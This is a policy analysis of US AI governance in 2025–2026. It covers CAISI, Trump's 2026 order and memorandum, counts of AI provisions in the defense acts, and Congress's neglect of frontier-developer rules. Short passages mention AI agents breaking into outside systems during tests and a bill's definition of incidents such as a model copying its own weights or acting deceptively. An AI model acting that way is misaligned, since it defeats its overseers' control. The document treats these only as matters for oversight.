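The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up under Biden to test advanced models, outlasted Biden's executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorized the center. A commerce secretary can therefore change its mission or close it without a vote in Congress, although Congress still decides how much money the department gets.

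A 2024 bill to put the institute into law cleared the Senate Commerce Committee but expired with that Congress. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized the center with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2029, though appropriators would still have had to provide the money. The center would have evaluated AI systems, monitored progress in AI and written voluntary guidelines.

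A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would protect the center's safety work only if it specified that work. If Congress simply told the center to "evaluate AI systems", a secretary could have it spend all its time comparing American models with Chinese ones.

### The 2026 order, memorandum and accord

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system for testing new AI models and gave officials 60 days to design it. They had to write a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it.

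A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq. The public release could come later than the release to partners.

The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model, so a developer can decline to take part. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside it. The order requires officials to consult the Commerce Department but does not mention CAISI. The center may still contribute, but Trump gave the leading role to agencies with more power.

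Obernolte and Trahan argued in their June op-ed that the order was not enough and that lasting rules would have to come from Congress. They are probably right about a mandatory system. A voluntary one might easily survive a change of president, because it puts little burden on companies and nobody has much reason to repeal it.

Three days later, Trump signed the national security memorandum that replaced NSM-25. A summary of the new memorandum in Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as one from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

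The White House text requires military and intelligence agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which is close to the opposite of loss of control. The requirement has no minimum number of users, so it would cover a powerful model with 50 users, which Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act does not require the Pentagon to assess.

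The memorandum can also be strongly enforced against companies, because agencies generally must end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year but must report it within 30 days to two of the president's assistants, though not to Congress.

Outsiders have much less power. The memorandum, like the June order, creates no right that anyone could enforce in court. It set deadlines in September and October for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a strategy for managing AI risks, and standard testing methods. It is unclear whether the agencies met them. One required annex is classified, and the White House reviews the strategy and the testing methods before any publication.

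The White House accord of September 29 is weaker than an executive order because it has no legal force. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company could stop complying without penalty, even if Trump never revoked the accord. The accord does apply to how the developers run themselves, which the 2026 defense act mostly does not cover. It is only about two months old, but it could prove more useful than its legal status suggests if the auditors publish critical findings.

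### What Congress put into law

The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of the fiscal 2021 defense act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. The AI act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and supported a network of research institutes. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The initiative ends in January 2031.

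The act has stayed in force under Biden and then under Trump, who had vetoed it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum uses the act's definition of AI. But the executive branch has kept control of much of what the act produced. The institute published the risk framework in 2023, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for revising it to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change. The administration could do this without Congress's approval because the act required a framework but left most of its contents open.

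The NSA's AI Security Center has a history much like CAISI's. The agency set it up on its own in 2023, and Congress wrote it into law in the fiscal 2025 defense act, as Kraus noted. A year later, Congress ordered the center to write guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage. Trump's June memorandum gave it a role in partnerships with willing companies. These could include sharing intelligence on threats, running joint attack exercises and helping to vet staff.

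The NSA's center kept its mission and the AI Safety Institute lost its name, but this may not be because only the center had a statute. The two also had different political support. Both administrations wanted the center to protect American technology from foreign governments, while some Republicans saw the institute as part of Biden's approach to regulation. With a statute, the institute might have kept its name, but the commerce secretary could still have changed its priorities.

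The bodies that Congress created in the 2026 defense act have not faced a comparable test. In early December 2026, the act was less than a year old, younger than Biden's order was when Trump revoked it, and the president who signed the act was still in office. Congress also gave the bodies end dates. The committee on general AI ends on December 31, 2027, 743 days after the act became law. If nothing changes, its legal basis will have lasted only about ten months longer than Biden's order did. The sandbox task force and assessment team both end in 2030.

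Sunsets can be useful, because a committee that has finished its work should close and an end date gives Congress a reason to review it. But the steering committee will end while Trump is still president, so its statute will never protect it from his successor.

### Rules that lasted without a statute

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is the oldest rule considered here. It has lasted since 2012 under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, although any defense secretary could have withdrawn it. Trump's June 2026 order called for updating it, not canceling it.

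The directive probably lasted so long because its approvals and waivers made it easy to work under. A stricter rule might have protected civilians better but would have given some defense secretary a reason to cancel it. The directive's survival is therefore evidence that a moderate rule can last without Congress, but much weaker evidence that a strict one could.

Congress did not enact the Pentagon's directive, but it helped make it harder to change quietly by requiring the Pentagon to report changes and waivers. A recent policy at the Department of Homeland Security shows why such reporting matters. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the directive that took effect there in September 2026 bans improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, including that ban. Tom Bowman of the Center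 for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could do so without telling Congress or setting an end date.

The waivers must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Congress could also require Homeland Security to report them, as the Pentagon must for autonomous weapons. That would take a few sentences of legislation and be much easier to agree on than a full set of surveillance rules.

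Biden's rules on investment in China lasted too, and Congress later wrote them into law. In 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a national emergency. The Treasury Department's regulations took effect on January 2, 2025, less than three weeks before Trump's inauguration. They ban some investments and require investors to notify the department about others, depending partly on how much computing power was used to train a Chinese AI system.

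Trump kept the outbound investment rules, and Kraus found them still in place in February 2026, after Congress had passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the 2026 defense act. The COINS Act gives Treasury clear authority to run and modify the program. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years, about nine times the roughly $17 million the department requested in early 2024. Appropriators still have to supply the money, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the amounts in defense acts have traditionally indicated how much Congress thinks such activities should receive.

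Biden's AI order and his investment order are useful to compare because he issued them in the same year and both applied to companies. Treasury had completed its regulations under the investment order, while Commerce had only proposed its own under the AI order. The investment rules also had an advantage in Congress and the White House because restricting money for Chinese AI had strong support among Republicans. That support was probably more important than the completed regulations, since Trump could have rescinded the investment order too. Without a statute, the program would also have lapsed if a president had not renewed the emergency every year. Congress removed much of that risk by putting the program into law.

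### Does the Pentagon meet Congress's deadlines?

Nobody seems to know how often the Pentagon sends its reports to Congress on time. GAO, Congress's auditor, looked into this because the fiscal 2021 defense act required it to. Elizabeth Field, a GAO official, told Federal News Network that the requirement perhaps reflected Congress's frustration with how long the reports took.

The Pentagon's data showed that new reporting requirements rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. In GAO's *Defense Management* (2022), officials said they did not consistently track whether reports arrived on time. About two-thirds of the active requirements had no fixed due date, because they applied only if some other event happened. The records were also unreliable, because the Pentagon's legislative affairs office would not mark a report as finished without a particular cover letter. A report that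 had reached Congress on time could therefore appear late.

GAO did find causes of delay. The Pentagon's legislative affairs office said it could take three to six months to find all the new requirements in the legislation and assign them to other offices. The 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025, so if the work took six months, the office might have assigned the last requirements around June 18, 2026, two days after the Pentagon owed Congress an update on security rules for AI contractors. The actual delay may have been shorter. Congress had begun sending the Pentagon spreadsheets of its requirements to speed up the process, and officials in seven of the 11 parts of the department that GAO interviewed said they could find their own duties within days or weeks.

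Three parts of the department also said they typically contested some of the requirements assigned to them, and one said it contested 25 to 50 percent. AI rules could easily cause more of these disputes, because purchasing, testing, cybersecurity and weapons policy belong to different offices.

A report that reaches Congress may still leave out what Congress asked for. The fiscal 2019 defense act required the Pentagon to explain how it would improve its reporting to Congress, with cost estimates and a schedule. The Pentagon's May 2019 report included neither the estimates nor the schedule. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Pentagon collect data on its performance, and the Pentagon agreed. As of February 2024, the online summary of GAO's *Defense Management* showed no update from the Pentagon on that work.

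The Pentagon's record of commenting on GAO's draft reports gives a rough idea of how it handles deadlines. GAO usually gives agencies 30 days to comment. Between May and November 2024, the Pentagon commented on 82 drafts and was late on 45 (55 percent), by an average of 29 days. Missing this deadline breaks no law, and comments on a draft are not reports to Congress, so the share of late reports to Congress could be higher or lower. But given these figures, it is hard to assume that the Pentagon met the 2026 act's AI deadlines just because they were set by law.

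Members of Congress usually cannot rely on a court to enforce a reporting deadline, because it is hard for anyone to show that a missing report injured them personally. They can withhold money instead, as the 2026 act did with part of the travel budget for Hegseth's office. One condition for releasing that money was a report on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Highlights* also lists copies of classified orders for military operations among the documents Hegseth had to hand over before the Pentagon could spend certain funds.

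Congress seems not to have attached a similar penalty to any of the act's AI deadlines. It could do so in the 2027 bill, for example by withholding some of the deputy secretary's travel money until he publishes the steering committee's report. This would probably get a report delivered, but it would not ensure the report's quality.

### How the cases compare

| Rule | Still in force? | Carried out? | Who can enforce it? | What it covers |
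|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, 2023 | No, revoked after 448 days | Partly; the reporting regulation was never finished | The government, while it lasted | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Yes, with a new name and mission | Yes | Nobody can compel a developer to take part | Models that developers agree to have tested |
| Trump's AI order, June 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Nobody can compel a developer to take part | Models with advanced cyber abilities |
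| Security memorandum, June 2026 | Yes | Unclear | The president, and agencies through contracts | Military and intelligence AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes, without legal force | Too early to tell | Nobody | Six companies |
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Yes, with a revision ordered | Hard to verify from outside | The Pentagon | Autonomous weapons |
| Rules on investment in China, 2023 | Yes, with a statute since 2025 | Yes | The Treasury Department | American investors |
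| National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | Yes | At least partly | Mainly Congress, through funding | Research and voluntary standards |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Yes, with a statute since 2024 | Yes | Mainly Congress, through funding | AI security |
| Pentagon AI bodies in the 2026 act | Yes, until 2027 to 2030 | Unclear | Mainly Congress, through funding | The Pentagon's own AI |

All the statutes are still in force, but so are most of the executive rules. Biden's AI order is the only entry in the table that a president canceled outright. It also placed the most demanding requirements on AI developers, so it is hard to tell how much its cancellation was due to its legal form and how much to its contents.

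### Was Congress the firmer ground?

Trump's record is the best evidence that laws have lasted better than executive orders. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense act, which contained the National AI Initiative Act, and Congress overrode him. When he returned to office four years later, he could revoke Biden's AI order with a signature, but repealing the National AI Initiative Act would have taken a vote in both chambers. An order is also weaker than a law while both are in force. The June 2026 order and memorandum both require agencies to act consistently with existing law, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws left those laws in force.

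This argument holds only if Trump wanted to end the AI initiative and the statute stopped him, which is doubtful. His objections to the 2021 act concerned the renaming of military bases and legal protections for social media companies, among other things. He had also started a federal AI research program by executive order in 2019. The initiative might well have survived as an executive order.

A better test would be a provision that an administration finds inconvenient. Section 1533 is a good candidate because its assessments could slow the Pentagon down, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. But its main deadline is June 2027, so there is little evidence yet about whether he will carry it out properly. Supporters of legislation must also assume that a duty does some good even when officials carry it out halfheartedly, which seems reasonable for a duty to notify Congress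 about a weapon but less convincing for a duty to write a strategy.

The opposing case is that Congress produced durable rules mostly where few people objected. It paid for research, and it wrote the NSA's center and the China investment rules into law after they already existed. On this view, rules last because both parties support them, and a statute is more a sign of that support than the reason they last. When the government required something unpopular with the industry, it used an executive order. The reporting duty in that order lasted 448 days, and Congress has not managed to replace it.

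That argument assumes that the agreement between the parties would have held without a statute, and it might not have. A president who wanted a trade deal with China could have dropped the investment rules as a concession, and after 14 years, Directive 3000.09 still depends on what Hegseth puts in the next version. The argument also assumes that Congress will stay as cautious as it has been so far. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its fines and audits, the law would cover much of what Biden's order did and would be far harder to revoke.

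The case against Congress better explains the record so far, but it is a poor reason to rely on executive orders for rules the parties disagree about, because a new president is most likely to revoke those. The choice then depends largely on the chance of passing a law. Biden's order lasted 448 days. A bill with the same reporting duty would have the same expected time in force if it had about a 12 percent chance of passing and lasted ten years once enacted. A bill with a higher chance would be the better choice, if officials carried out both rules equally well.

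Advocates do not always have to choose between an order and a law, since a president can issue an order while Congress works on a bill. The order may reduce the pressure on members to act, but it can also give them a working program to copy, as the investment rules did.

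## Which AI risks did Congress act on?

Congress's AI laws have mostly stayed in force, but they cover some risks much more than others. By a fairly inclusive count, the 2026 defense act has 26 AI provisions. Eleven mainly help the government adopt AI faster, ten protect AI systems or American technology from foreign adversaries, four concern testing and oversight, and one concerns AGI. None sets rules for a company because it trains frontier models.

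### Counting the 2026 act

The number of AI provisions in the FY 2026 defense act depends on what counts as one. Basumallik and colleagues found nearly two dozen. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs the AGORA database of AI laws, counted 37, including a working group on the companies that make small drones. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), an analysis for contractors, listed 20 and called that nearly triple the number in the previous year's act.

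The total of 26 combines GovWin IQ's 20 sections with six provisions that cover AI or autonomous weapons by name, according to Kraus, the Observatory or the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The six are Sections 1019, 1061, 1542, 5301 and 6604, and the COINS Act on investment in China, which counts as one. Sections on drones, batteries, robots, data centers or software in general don't count. Each provision appears once, under its main purpose.

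| Main purpose | Applies only to the government | Reaches companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption, including research | Sections 224, 245, 347, 350, 547, 1007, 1019, 1234, 1534, 1542, 5301 | None | 11 |
| Security against adversaries | Sections 1512, 1515, 6601, 6604, 6616, 6703, 6708 | Contractors: Sections 1513, 1532. Investors: COINS Act | 10 |
| Testing and oversight | Sections 1061, 1533, 6602, 6603 | None | 4 |
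| Planning for AGI | Section 1535 | None | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 3 | 26 |

The adoption group includes trials of commercial AI for logistics and vehicle repair, a Navy trial of generative AI for training, and permission to use AI to audit the Pentagon's accounts. The security group includes two bans on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, one for the Pentagon and one for the intelligence agencies.

Some sections could count as either adoption or testing. Under Section 6602, intelligence agencies must both share AI systems and evaluate them. Section 1534 creates isolated sandboxes, which staff can use to learn about AI or to test it. Adoption would outnumber testing 12 to 3 if both sections counted as adoption, and 10 to 5 if both counted as testing. The count also gives a small Navy trial the same weight as the whole COINS Act, so it is a better guide to what Congress paid attention to than to how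 much each provision will achieve.

### Counting the 2027 bill

The 2027 defense bill has no final text, so any count of it is provisional. The Senate column below relies on the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill, the table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), and Field's comparison of the two chambers' texts. The House column covers the subcommittee's May text, so it may be missing items added by later amendments. Some of the Senate items may be instructions in the committee's report, and those would not be legally binding.

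| Main purpose | Senate committee's bill | House subcommittee's text | Chip bills cleared for the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption, including research | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Security against adversaries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Testing and oversight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Planning for AGI | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Senate's items on adopting AI are a department-wide system for running AI agents "at scale and speed", a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, and two briefings on using AI. Its items on security are standards for securing AI agents, a yearly assessment of how much AI chips help China's military, and a contract rule against training commercial models on government data. For oversight, the committee would write the review of autonomous weapons into law and assess whether soldiers who rely on AI are losing essential skills. The House items are the 30-day goal for deploying new models,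 the incident program, and the revised policy on autonomous weapons.

Of these 15 proposals, 11 apply only to the government. The contract rule on data would apply to contractors, and the three chip bills would restrict companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment.

None of the 15 is mainly about AGI, though at least one group asked for more. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from an organization that supports veterans in Congress, proposed adding progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military and threats from AGI to the Pentagon AI chief's duties. The Senate committee's summary says that the bill extends the China report to 2032 but does not mention AGI.

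### Did Congress pair safety with innovation?

Kraus concluded that the 2026 act combined provisions on innovation with many on safety, while making the United States less dependent on China. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) similarly described the act, unlike Trump's AI Action Plan, as "not all gas, no brakes".

The number of safety provisions in the act depends on what safety includes. Kraus discusses eight of the 26 provisions under the heading of safety, security and oversight. Three of them protect AI from thieves, saboteurs and hackers, which leaves five that deal mainly with how AI systems behave or how people use them, compared with 11 that promote adoption.

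The deadlines are also uneven. Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models and, according to GovWin IQ, gave the military services 90 days to start trials of AI for vehicle maintenance. The Pentagon has until January 2028, more than two years after enactment, to assess its own major AI systems. Some of this difference is reasonable, because deleting one company's software is much easier than designing a test that works for hundreds of uses. But Congress could have required the Pentagon to test a few of its riskiest systems early, while the team was still writing the full framework.

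### One committee, two kinds of supporter

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) named five provisions as wins for responsible AI. They cover all four purposes in the count: one on adoption, one on security, two on testing, and the steering committee on AGI. ARI included the logistics trials because it regards logistics as a low-risk place for the military to start using AI. That seems sensible, since an officer can usually correct a bad delivery schedule before anyone gets hurt.

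ARI said it had advocated the contractor security rules, helped keep the testing section in the bill through the final negotiations, and helped shape both chambers' versions of the AGI committee. Its list is therefore partly a record of what it lobbied for. The list is good evidence that safety groups can influence the defense bill, but weaker evidence that the bill deals with the most serious risks.

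The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also listed the AGI committee among its priorities in the act. Its December 2025 fact sheet put the committee under "Government Efficiency and Readiness", next to the logistics trials and a faster way to test new software. ARI valued the committee mainly for monitoring and governing powerful AI before it arrives, but also said it would keep the United States from falling behind.

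Groups have also described the sandboxes in contrasting ways. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* presents them as a way to spur emerging technologies. The America First Policy Institute listed them under "Human Dignity and Trust" and described them as places to test systems safely before deployment.

This ambiguity probably helped the provisions pass, because each side could vote for the part it wanted. But the ambiguity also lets Pentagon officials choose which part to emphasize. If the AGI committee's report contained a detailed plan for buying advanced AI and two vague pages on human control, the America First Policy Institute could still call it a success. ARI would find it harder to do so, but by then could do little to change the report.

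### What the act left out

Critics are right that Congress left out rules for the companies that build frontier AI. No provision in the 2026 act requires a developer to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an incident because of what the model can do.

The defense bill doesn't seem to have contained any such rules for negotiators to remove. GovWin IQ found that nearly all the AI provisions in the drafts reached the final act. The two it listed as dropped were a Senate plan for an AI platform to warn of missile threats and a House plan for between two and 12 generative AI projects. Its list is incomplete because it focused on provisions for contractors. It omits the GAIN AI Act, but that act would have governed who could buy chips and would not have made any model safer.

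Toh made a related criticism, that Congress was pushing agencies to depend more on the tech industry, and to do so faster. He called the rules on intelligence agencies' AI "threadbare" compared with Biden's 2024 guidance, which included reviews by an independent authority and channels for whistleblowers. He also credited Congress with making oversight of this AI a legal requirement, whereas Biden's guidance had let agencies waive many of its safeguards.

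### Why Congress chose these risks

Committee jurisdiction explains part of the pattern, because it makes rules for the Pentagon easier to pass than rules for developers. Even a bill on frontier models can stay with the Armed Services Committee if it works through defense contracts. For example, the Senate sent Senator Gillibrand's military AI bill to that committee in June 2026, while the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees that cover broader subjects.

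But committee jurisdiction cannot explain everything, because the COINS Act gives powers to the Treasury Department and still became law as part of the defense act. The three chip bills also belong to other committees, whose leaders agreed to include them in the defense bill. Rules for AI developers could be added the same way if the chairs responsible for them agreed.

The exceptions all involve competition with China. Six of the ten security provisions in the 2026 act deal with China or Chinese companies. Only four measures in the two counts, the COINS Act and the three chip bills, would bind companies outside a government contract, and all four are aimed mainly at China. Members who dislike regulation can support a limit on American companies if it denies something to a rival. A rule requiring American developers to test their own models has no such benefit, and opponents can argue that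 it would help China catch up.

Industry resistance also matters, though companies don't always win, as Nvidia found with the 2026 chip bills. No measure aimed at frontier developers has yet had as much support in Congress as those bills.

Finally, Congress can easily give orders to federal agencies, which may complain about a report but do not run ads against the members who required it. Such orders are also easy to repeal. According to Field, the House's 2027 bill would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements, and the Senate's would repeal dozens of earlier provisions. Fewer reports might give the Pentagon more time for the important ones, but Congress could also cancel a useful AI report in a long list of repeals that few members read.

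### How far do contracts reach developers?

One reply to the critics is that Congress does regulate developers when it sets conditions for selling to the Pentagon. ARI argues that the security rules in Section 1513 will give vendors a market incentive to design secure systems from the start. Other customers could benefit too, but a company can avoid the rules by not selling to the Pentagon. The Senate's proposed rule on government data would go further in one respect by limiting what a developer may use to train a model. But it is meant to protect the government's information and would not make the model's behavior safer.

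The Pentagon also has to be willing to enforce its contract conditions, and its record with vendors is mixed. Toh described a memo in which the Army's chief technology officer called a battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies a "black box". The Army could not control who had access to what, though it later said it had mitigated the problems.

The 2026 act also reduced what some contractors must disclose. Congress raised the contract value at which companies must certify their cost data from $2 million to $10 million, and exempted "nontraditional" contractors, which include many tech firms. These changes concern prices, but they suggest that Congress wanted to make it easier for such companies to sell to the Pentagon, a goal that is hard to combine with strict conditions.

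In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power to loosen limits on AI, and Trump's June memorandum took the same approach. Unless Congress specifies what contract rules must contain, the officials who write them decide how strict they are.

Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), shows how much more Congress could do through contracts. It defines a class of contractors that provide frontier models to the Pentagon. It also defines a set of incidents, which includes attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a secure system and previously undisclosed behavior that poses a significant risk to national security or the Pentagon, such as deception, "unauthorized autonomous action" and automated research toward more powerful AI. The definition of an incident is not limited to the Pentagon's copy of the model, so it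 could cover some events in a developer's own laboratory.

A weakness of the bill is that a model counts as frontier only if the Secretary of Defense designates it, in consultation with other officials. A secretary who put speed first could designate very few models.

### Security or loss of control?

Rules on military use of AI have been much more successful in Congress than rules on AI developers. In the 2026 act, 23 of the 26 provisions apply only to the government, two apply to its contractors, and one, the COINS Act, applies to investors. Some of the 23, such as the embassy program, are not about the military but still concern the government's own use of AI.

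Congress also gave more attention to security than to loss of control. Ten provisions in the act are mainly about foreign adversaries or hostile attacks, and none is mainly about an AI system acting outside its operators' intentions. The four testing provisions and the AGI committee could help with loss of control, but Congress left the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to decide how hard to look for it.

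The two risks overlap, so the count somewhat understates what Congress has done. Suppose the Pentagon gives an AI agent a password that works only on the system for ordering spare parts. A hacker who hijacks the agent cannot easily use it to enter the payroll system, and the agent cannot easily enter it on its own either. The Senate committee wants standards for securing agents, which could limit both kinds of damage. The standards would help less if an agent misused the access it was supposed to have, for example by ordering thousands of parts nobody needed.

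The 2027 texts put more emphasis on loss of control, through the Senate's rules on stopping autonomous weapons and both chambers' provisions on incident reports. Testing and oversight account for four of the 12 House and Senate items, compared with four of 26 provisions in the 2026 act. The numbers are small and the House and Senate texts overlap, but the committees are clearly paying more attention to the subject.

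Gillibrand's bill would have gone further by requiring an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve each high-consequence use of AI in writing, after tests in realistic conditions. The Armed Services Committees would normally have received 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of use. The bill's categories include cyber operations that affect outside networks, however many people use the AI. The 50 specialists planning cyberattacks, whose model the Pentagon can leave unassessed under the 2026 act, would therefore have needed approval before using it in a real operation.

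### Did the summer incidents change anything?

In summer 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during tests. These incidents changed some stand-alone proposals but seem to have changed very little in the defense bill.

The defense bill's incident reporting predates the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it was not a response to it. The House committee's leaders released their draft on May 26, and both committees filed their bills on June 15, according to the Congressional Research Service's timeline. Gillibrand introduced her list of incidents on June 2. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, a note by the law firm Wiley, connects the House program with federal work on AI incidents that Trump's AI Action Plan had already called for.

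The House passed its bill on July 22, so members had a few days to respond to the break-in on the floor. But they could offer only the 320 amendments that the Rules Committee had allowed, and most of those must have been written before the break-in. The full Senate never took up its bill. By the time members had read the investigations published in late August, only the negotiators could still change the text.

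The breach had a larger effect outside the defense bill. It prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, and Trahan later strengthened the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues reported that the new House AI caucus plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, drawing on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. They also reported that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

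It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a June draft, already covered incident reports and model suspensions. Trahan also had other reasons to strengthen it once Democrats had won both chambers. The incidents probably made new rules easier to defend in public, and they gave the sponsors specific gaps to fix.

The New York Times broke the Nvidia story on October 29, and by early December congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for the final defense text. By then, nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, they had not publicly agreed to add any rule on frontier developers. The chip bills were already well advanced when the Nvidia scandal broke. But the Energy and Commerce Committee had not voted on the FRONTIER Act, so negotiators had no committee-approved text on developers to add.
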